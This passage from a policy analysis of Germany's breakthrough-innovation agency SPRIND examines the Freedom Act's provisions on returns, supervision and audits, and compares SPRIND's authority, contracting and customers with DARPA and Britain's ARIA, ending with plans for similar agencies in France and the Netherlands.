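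**Reuse of returns.** When SPRIND sells shares or earns money from intellectual property, half the proceeds should go back into funding breakthrough innovation, and the other half goes to the general federal budget. Cantner called this a second tax, since the state would also benefit from the taxes and jobs that successful companies bring. Laguna feared that officials would come to expect income and press SPRIND to take money out of projects too early. Parliament kept the equal split but added that SPRIND can also carry over any surplus a project earns beyond the federal money spent on it, if the budget allows.

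This seems a reasonable compromise for a young agency with almost no returns to share. It would matter much more if one of its companies became very valuable.

Section 2 makes the research ministry SPRIND's sole supervisor. Besides checking that SPRIND obeys the law, the ministry should concentrate on whether it has suitable procedures and works economically. The ministry has an unlimited right to information, and SPRIND must report any legal breaches, doubts or difficulties without delay. The government explained that the ministry would not approve or forbid individual projects.

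Laguna and Cantner wanted to abolish this ministry supervision and leave oversight to the supervisory board. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf*, a comment on an earlier draft, the Startup-Verband warned that start-ups would see SPRIND as a political agency if the ministry judged individual funding decisions.

Parliament kept ministry supervision of SPRIND. There is a good argument for this, because SPRIND now exercises public authority and someone answerable to parliament should be able to check how it uses it. The critics were right that the supervision overlaps with the board's work. But the federal government can overrule the board anyway, so removing ministry supervision would have given SPRIND less additional independence than they suggested.

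Section 6 puts into law the audit rights that the Federal Audit Office already had under SPRIND's articles of association. Section 7 required the research ministry to evaluate SPRIND's funding by the end of 2024. The committee added a second evaluation, on whether the ministry supervises SPRIND efficiently and effectively. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) specified that this evaluation should cover the period up to 31 December 2025. The evaluation report was due a month later and was to be the basis for considering changes to the law. Under section 8, SPRIND must cover claims against the federal government for damage that SPRIND causes deliberately or negligently while carrying out its funding tasks.

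### After the Act

SPRIND began to use its new powers in 2024. At the end of 2023 it had no shareholdings or convertible loans. A year later it had about €5 million in shareholdings, almost all of it in the fusion company Marvel Fusion, and €12.5 million in convertible loans. Of the loans, €7 million had gone to CPTx, the biotechnology company from the antivirals Challenge, and €5.5 million to a company called Oliment.

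At the end of 2024, SPRIND still held in trust €243.8 million of loans to its project companies, about 14 times as much as its new shareholdings and convertible loans combined. It had founded another project company, Plectonic Logibody, in February 2024, presumably the last of the 14 that the supervisory board had approved before the Act.

In early 2024 SPRIND's supervisory board said that SPRIND should use the new instruments instead of founding new subsidiaries, and that some of the existing companies should switch to them. Converting a company is harder than founding one, because SPRIND has to negotiate over shares, debts and patents with everyone involved. Laguna had already warned that conversion would not work for every company.

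The board expected that the research ministry, which supervises SPRIND, would normally step in only if the board itself or an outside body, such as the Federal Audit Office or parliament's budget committee, objected to something. The board also thought that SPRIND could now pay competitive salaries, although, unlike private funds, it still could not offer its innovation managers a share of the profits.

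Funding remained the main difficulty. The board wanted a multi-year budget because annual funding made it hard to invest in start-ups, especially those developing advanced technology. Such companies need several rounds of funding, and private investors may propose a joint round at any time of year. The Act makes it easier for SPRIND to agree quickly, but only if it has money left in that year's budget or carried over from an earlier one.

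## SPRIND compared with DARPA and ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest European counterpart to SPRIND. Both are civilian agencies that borrowed parts of the DARPA model and can fund research in almost any field. But Britain wrote most of ARIA's freedoms into law before the agency opened.

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* set up ARIA as a public body separate from the Crown. ARIA may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but is likely to fail. It can award grants and prizes, make loans, invest in companies and found its own. Ministers can direct it only in the interests of national security, so they cannot normally tell it whom to fund. According to the official notes on the Act, a minister could use this power to stop a particular partnership. Under the UK government's *ARIA Framework Agreement*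 (2023), ARIA chooses its own programmes, and people with technical expertise decide which projects receive money.

ARIA is also exempt from the usual procurement rules and from the Freedom of Information Act. The law firm Mills & Reeve expected this to make it more nimble than Britain's existing research funders. The second exemption also makes ARIA harder to scrutinise, because outsiders cannot demand documents from it as they can from other public bodies. ARIA must still publish an annual report, and the state auditor examines its accounts.

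Ministers have kept some influence over ARIA. They appoint its chair, can attach conditions to its funding, and must approve staff pay. But they cannot dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act was passed.

ARIA's first programme directors joined in October 2023, nine months after the agency was legally established. Each explores a neglected area of research and designs a programme within it. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), a second group arrived in April 2025, and by March 2026 the agency had 15 programmes. Renaissance Philanthropy puts ARIA's budget at £220 million a year, rising to £400 million by 2029/30. ARIA has spent less than that, with £30.7 million in 2024–25 and £152.3 million in 2025–26.

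| | DARPA | SPRIND | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Agency within the US Defense Department | Limited company owned by the federal government | Statutory body separate from the Crown |
| Annual budget | About €4 billion | Over €300 million, including money from other ministries | £220 million, rising to £400 million by 2029/30 |
| Staff | 200–250, including about 100 programme managers | About 170 | 86 |
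| Who starts a programme | Programme manager, with superiors' approval | Internal committee; supervisory board for Challenges and projects over €10 million | Programme director, with ARIA's approval |
| Who stops funding | Programme manager | Jury in Challenges; otherwise SPRIND, usually by letting a contract end | Programme director can stop projects |
| Contracting powers | Contracts, grants and Other Transactions | Pre-commercial procurement, validation contracts, grants, loans and shares | Contracts outside normal procurement rules, grants, loans, prizes and shares |
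| Intellectual property | Varies by contract | Teams generally keep it; SPRIND can use it under a non-exclusive licence | The Act sets no general rule; ARIA can set conditions |
| Expected user | US armed forces | Mostly private markets, sometimes public bodies | Mostly private markets, sometimes public bodies |

DARPA's budget is about 13 times SPRIND's. Germany's economy is roughly a sixth the size of America's, so a German equivalent funded in proportion to GDP would have about €670 million, a little over twice SPRIND's budget. The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation argues that, adjusted for GDP, such an agency would need several times what SPRIND has now, which looks too high.

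### Who has the authority

Renaissance Philanthropy's benchmark for the Dutch government, published in January 2026, treats programme managers' autonomy as a minimum requirement and warns that committees turn ARPA-style agencies back into ordinary grant-makers. It also separates permission to start a programme from the authority to run it. Most of the successful agencies use a light approval process before launch, then let the manager stop projects or move money between teams.

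By this standard, SPRIND's internal committee is a fairly small problem, since DARPA's programme managers also need approval before they start. The supervisory board is a bigger obstacle, because it approves every Challenge and makes the final decision on projects over €10 million.

The task force was divided over whether France should have such a board. Some members thought any board between the state and the director departs from the ARPA model, while others thought a board can hold the director to account without interfering in programmes. Both sides agreed that the board must not become a programme committee, but SPRIND's board comes close to being one when it votes on individual Challenges.

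SPRIND differs more from DARPA once the work has begun. A DARPA manager can move money between teams whenever the evidence changes, whereas the jury in a SPRIND Challenge decides on funding at the end of each stage. Jurors may find it easier to drop a team than a manager would after choosing it and working with it for a year. But a jury that meets so rarely cannot easily respond to a surprising result halfway through a stage.

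ARIA is closer to DARPA in this respect. In 2025–26 it changed parts of its Safeguarded AI programme and doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, which seeks cheaper ways to run AI. The extra money included £50 million for a laboratory where start-ups can test new hardware. However, changing or expanding a programme is easier than closing one. Depending on one person has also proved a risk at ARIA, which paused work on a planned programme about collective decision-making while the programme director, Nicole Wheeler, was on extended leave.

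The benchmark provides only limited evidence against committees. Renaissance Philanthropy compared how six ARPA-type agencies operate, mostly using documents and interviews, but did not evaluate their programmes. The comparison included no committee-run agency, so it could not show that committees produce worse results. Its conclusion is plausible but rests largely on the judgement of people who know and like the model.

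The Franco-German task force describes SPRIND's innovation managers as highly autonomous. But they cannot allocate money quickly on their own conviction, as the task force wants programme managers in France to be able to do.

SPRIND's independence from ministers also depends partly on their goodwill. The research ministry can give the company instructions and change its purpose, though the task force reports that the ministry tries to limit its own influence. SPRIND has gone ahead with Challenges that the ministry's leaders openly called unreasonable. A less tolerant minister would have more legal power to stop them than a British minister has over ARIA.

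### Contracts

Much of DARPA's speed comes from agreements called Other Transactions, which US law defines mainly as agreements other than standard procurement contracts and grants. The federal procurement rulebook does not apply to them, so the agency and its partner can negotiate milestones, payments, and rights to data and patents to suit the project. DARPA uses these agreements mainly for prototypes and to attract companies that do not normally work for the government. In some cases, they can also cover production after the prototype.

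SPRIND has no single instrument this flexible, so it has to combine pre-commercial procurement, validation contracts, and the grants, loans and shareholdings that the Freedom Act allowed. Pre-commercial procurement also does not cover buying the finished product.

EU law has a procedure, the innovation partnership, that combines development and purchase in one contract. It would be most useful to SPRIND if another public body wanted to buy the result, since SPRIND itself has little use for products such as a power plant or an antiviral drug.

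ARIA has fewer restrictions. ARIA (2026) planned to award £3.1 million in contracts, after a "market assessment", to partners on a programme to develop long-lasting atmospheric platforms. It also planned to give a £30,000 neurotechnology consultancy contract directly to a supplier.

The practical difference is smaller in Challenges, where SPRIND can already sign contracts worth millions within days of a jury's decision. Even here, according to the task force, SPRIND's ministry once refused to accept a legally valid use of a procurement instrument until another ministry approved it. Contracting is probably the part of the DARPA model that SPRIND has reproduced best, although SPRIND needs several instruments where DARPA can use one.

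### Customers

DARPA's customer is much harder to reproduce. *Enabling Mission Impact* (Fu, Frølund and Murray, 2025) describes how DARPA developed a handheld receiver for satellite navigation. Soldiers had told the agency that existing receivers were too heavy to carry on missions. The programme manager, Sherman Karp, set out to build a battery-powered one weighing no more than ten pounds (about 4.5 kilograms). Five defence contractors worked on prototypes, and two went on to full-scale development.

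This programme benefited from having a military customer. Soldiers supplied a goal precise enough to compare the contractors against, and the Defense Department could afford to buy the finished product.

Eoin O'Sullivan, who directs a centre for innovation policy at Cambridge, contrasted DARPA with the energy agency ARPA-E in an interview for *ARIA and the value of challenge-led innovation* (Naselli, 2021). ARPA-E has no customer like DARPA's, he said, so it had to set up a team to help its projects reach the market and work harder to involve venture capital.

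SPRIND and ARIA are mostly in ARPA-E's position. ARIA relies on nine "Activation Partners", organisations that help researchers with engineering, recruitment or founding companies. One of them, Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who founded 26 companies. These companies raised just over £7.5 million in total, an average of about £290,000 each. That is a reasonable start for new companies, but it doesn't give them a customer willing to order thousands of units. ARIA is also recruiting a Chief Translation Officer to help get its results into use.

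Some SPRIND projects have a more obvious public user. The agency has funded prototypes for a digital identity wallet, and in December 2025 it announced a joint Challenge with Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, on defence against drones. Drone defence is much closer to DARPA's work than most of SPRIND's earlier projects are. Police forces, airports and armies might buy the results, although a Challenge does not commit them to do so.

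The task force suggests finding a public body in defence, health or energy that already buys new technology, and involving it from the start. This is sensible but would not suit every project. Selling to public bodies can overwhelm a small company with paperwork, and if an official buys a product to help an innovation agency, other customers may not want it. For most civilian technologies, the task force considers established industrial companies even more important as first customers.

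### Freedom at the start or later

SPRIND started work before ARIA, despite ARIA's early freedoms. The British government announced its plan for ARIA in December 2019, the same month Germany founded SPRIND, according to the notes on the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022). By the time ARIA's first programme directors arrived in October 2023, SPRIND had been running Challenges for almost two years. The British experience suggests that the German research ministry was realistic when it warned Laguna de la Vera how long a law would take.

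Because SPRIND started earlier than ARIA, it had to found a project company for every large project and burden it with debt. ARIA could give grants or buy shares from its first day. The British government also appointed ARIA's chair and chief executive six months before the agency opened, and they used that time to help shape it.

Renaissance Philanthropy warns that restrictions on hiring and contracting in an agency's first years can give it slow habits that are hard to undo. SPRIND's project companies are a good example, since a year after the Freedom Act, SPRIND still had far more money tied up in them than in new investments.

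SPRIND and ARIA are both still subject to annual budgets. Parliament sets ARIA a spending limit each year, and in 2025–26 the agency spent £31.7 million less than its limit of about £184 million, a shortfall of about 17 per cent. ARIA says it does not aim to spend the full amount, because it adjusts funding as results come in. SPRIND could carry over a similar share under the Freedom Act, provided the German budget allowed it.

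### Should Europe copy DARPA?

Benjamin Reinhardt, an American entrepreneur who wrote a detailed guide to DARPA, told Science|Business that Europe should not try to copy it. He thinks DARPA is very good at inventing technologies but not necessarily at creating industries, at least not as quickly as governments would like. He also thinks its method works less well than it used to, because many of the independent research organisations that once did its work have disappeared and the pressure to make money keeps start-ups from taking on its research projects.

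Reinhardt is particularly doubtful about funding start-ups, as SPRIND does, because they might succeed anyway. At its best, DARPA paid for technologies that would otherwise have arrived at least a decade later or never. The criticism is serious. Reverion, which found plenty of investors without SPRIND, might have succeeded anyway, although SPRIND's earlier support may have helped attract them. The antivirals Challenge, which private companies had little reason to pay for, is easier to defend.

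Reinhardt also worries that a technology invented in one European country, especially a small one, may make its money elsewhere. According to the task force, SPRIND gains the right to use a team's technology if the company moves outside Europe. That would preserve access to the technology but would not bring back the jobs or tax revenue.

Reinhardt still wants European countries to try many different designs for new agencies, and he advised Dutch officials on theirs. He therefore doesn't see SPRIND's differences from DARPA as a fault, though he may think it has chosen some of the wrong ones.

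Fu and colleagues argue that the DARPA model suits only fields with a well-defined problem and enough capable teams for the manager to choose between. They contrast the navigation receiver with the EU's Graphene Flagship, which began in 2013 and was supposed to take graphene from the laboratory into society within ten years while creating growth and jobs. A goal this broad gives a manager little basis for stopping one project and expanding another. They recommend building up the research community first in a young field with few teams.

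Renaissance Philanthropy is more optimistic. It thinks the ARPA model can work in defence, energy or health, and that the field mainly affects how results reach their users. Fu and colleagues have the stronger argument, since competition between teams is of little use if there are hardly any teams. SPRIND can avoid this problem because it chooses its topics, and the number of applications for its early Challenges suggests that those fields had enough competitors.

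O'Sullivan also doubts that every scientific problem suits an ARPA-type agency. He thinks the model works best when engineers are beginning to apply a discovery but still need scientists to explain why it does or does not work. In 2021 he said it was too early to judge ARPA-E, which was founded in 2009 and was already older than SPRIND is now, because the key phase of a new technology can last 15 to 20 years or more.

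### Plans in France and the Netherlands

The French president and the German chancellor commissioned the task force's report, published in June 2026. SPRIND's director, Laguna, co-chaired the task force with Nicolas Dufourcq, head of the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Dufourcq also had an interest, since the report recommends that the new French body work closely with his bank. Thomas Kalil, chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, was a member too. The report and the Dutch benchmark are therefore not fully independent endorsements of SPRIND.

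France already has a €54 billion investment programme, France 2030, which includes competitions and support for high-risk research. The task force thinks it still lacks a small agency whose programme managers can make risky bets on their own authority. It recommends several of SPRIND's practices:

- opening competitions to teams from across Europe
- making funding decisions within days or weeks
- leaving intellectual property with the teams
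- hiring programme managers for three to five years
- accepting the pitch documents that start-ups already have instead of making them fill in special forms

It also concluded from SPRIND's difficulties that France should give its agency autonomy and a multi-year budget from the beginning, because these are much harder to win later. The members did not agree on whether this requires a special law. Some of the freedoms in Germany's Freedom Act could in principle have been granted by other means, but a law offers stronger protection.

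The task force wants the French agency to run joint Challenges with SPRIND, using shared juries but no permanent Franco-German committee to manage them. France had not yet created the agency when the report came out, and the task force called for it to start work within months.

While exploring a National Agency for Disruptive Innovation (NADI), the Dutch government had Renaissance Philanthropy compare the six agencies. The benchmark presents SPRIND as a model for working within EU law, especially through staged competitions, investment alongside private funds, and licences that let the state use the results. It also recommends appointing NADI's leaders early, so that officials do not settle everything before the leaders arrive.

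The benchmark left the most important choices to the Dutch government, including NADI's legal form, its funding instruments and how much power its programme managers would have. It suggested six months of preparation, then a year with one to three pilot programmes, and expansion only after that. In June 2026, Dufourcq wrote that the Netherlands was setting up its agency, and the task force named NADI as a possible partner for joint Challenges.
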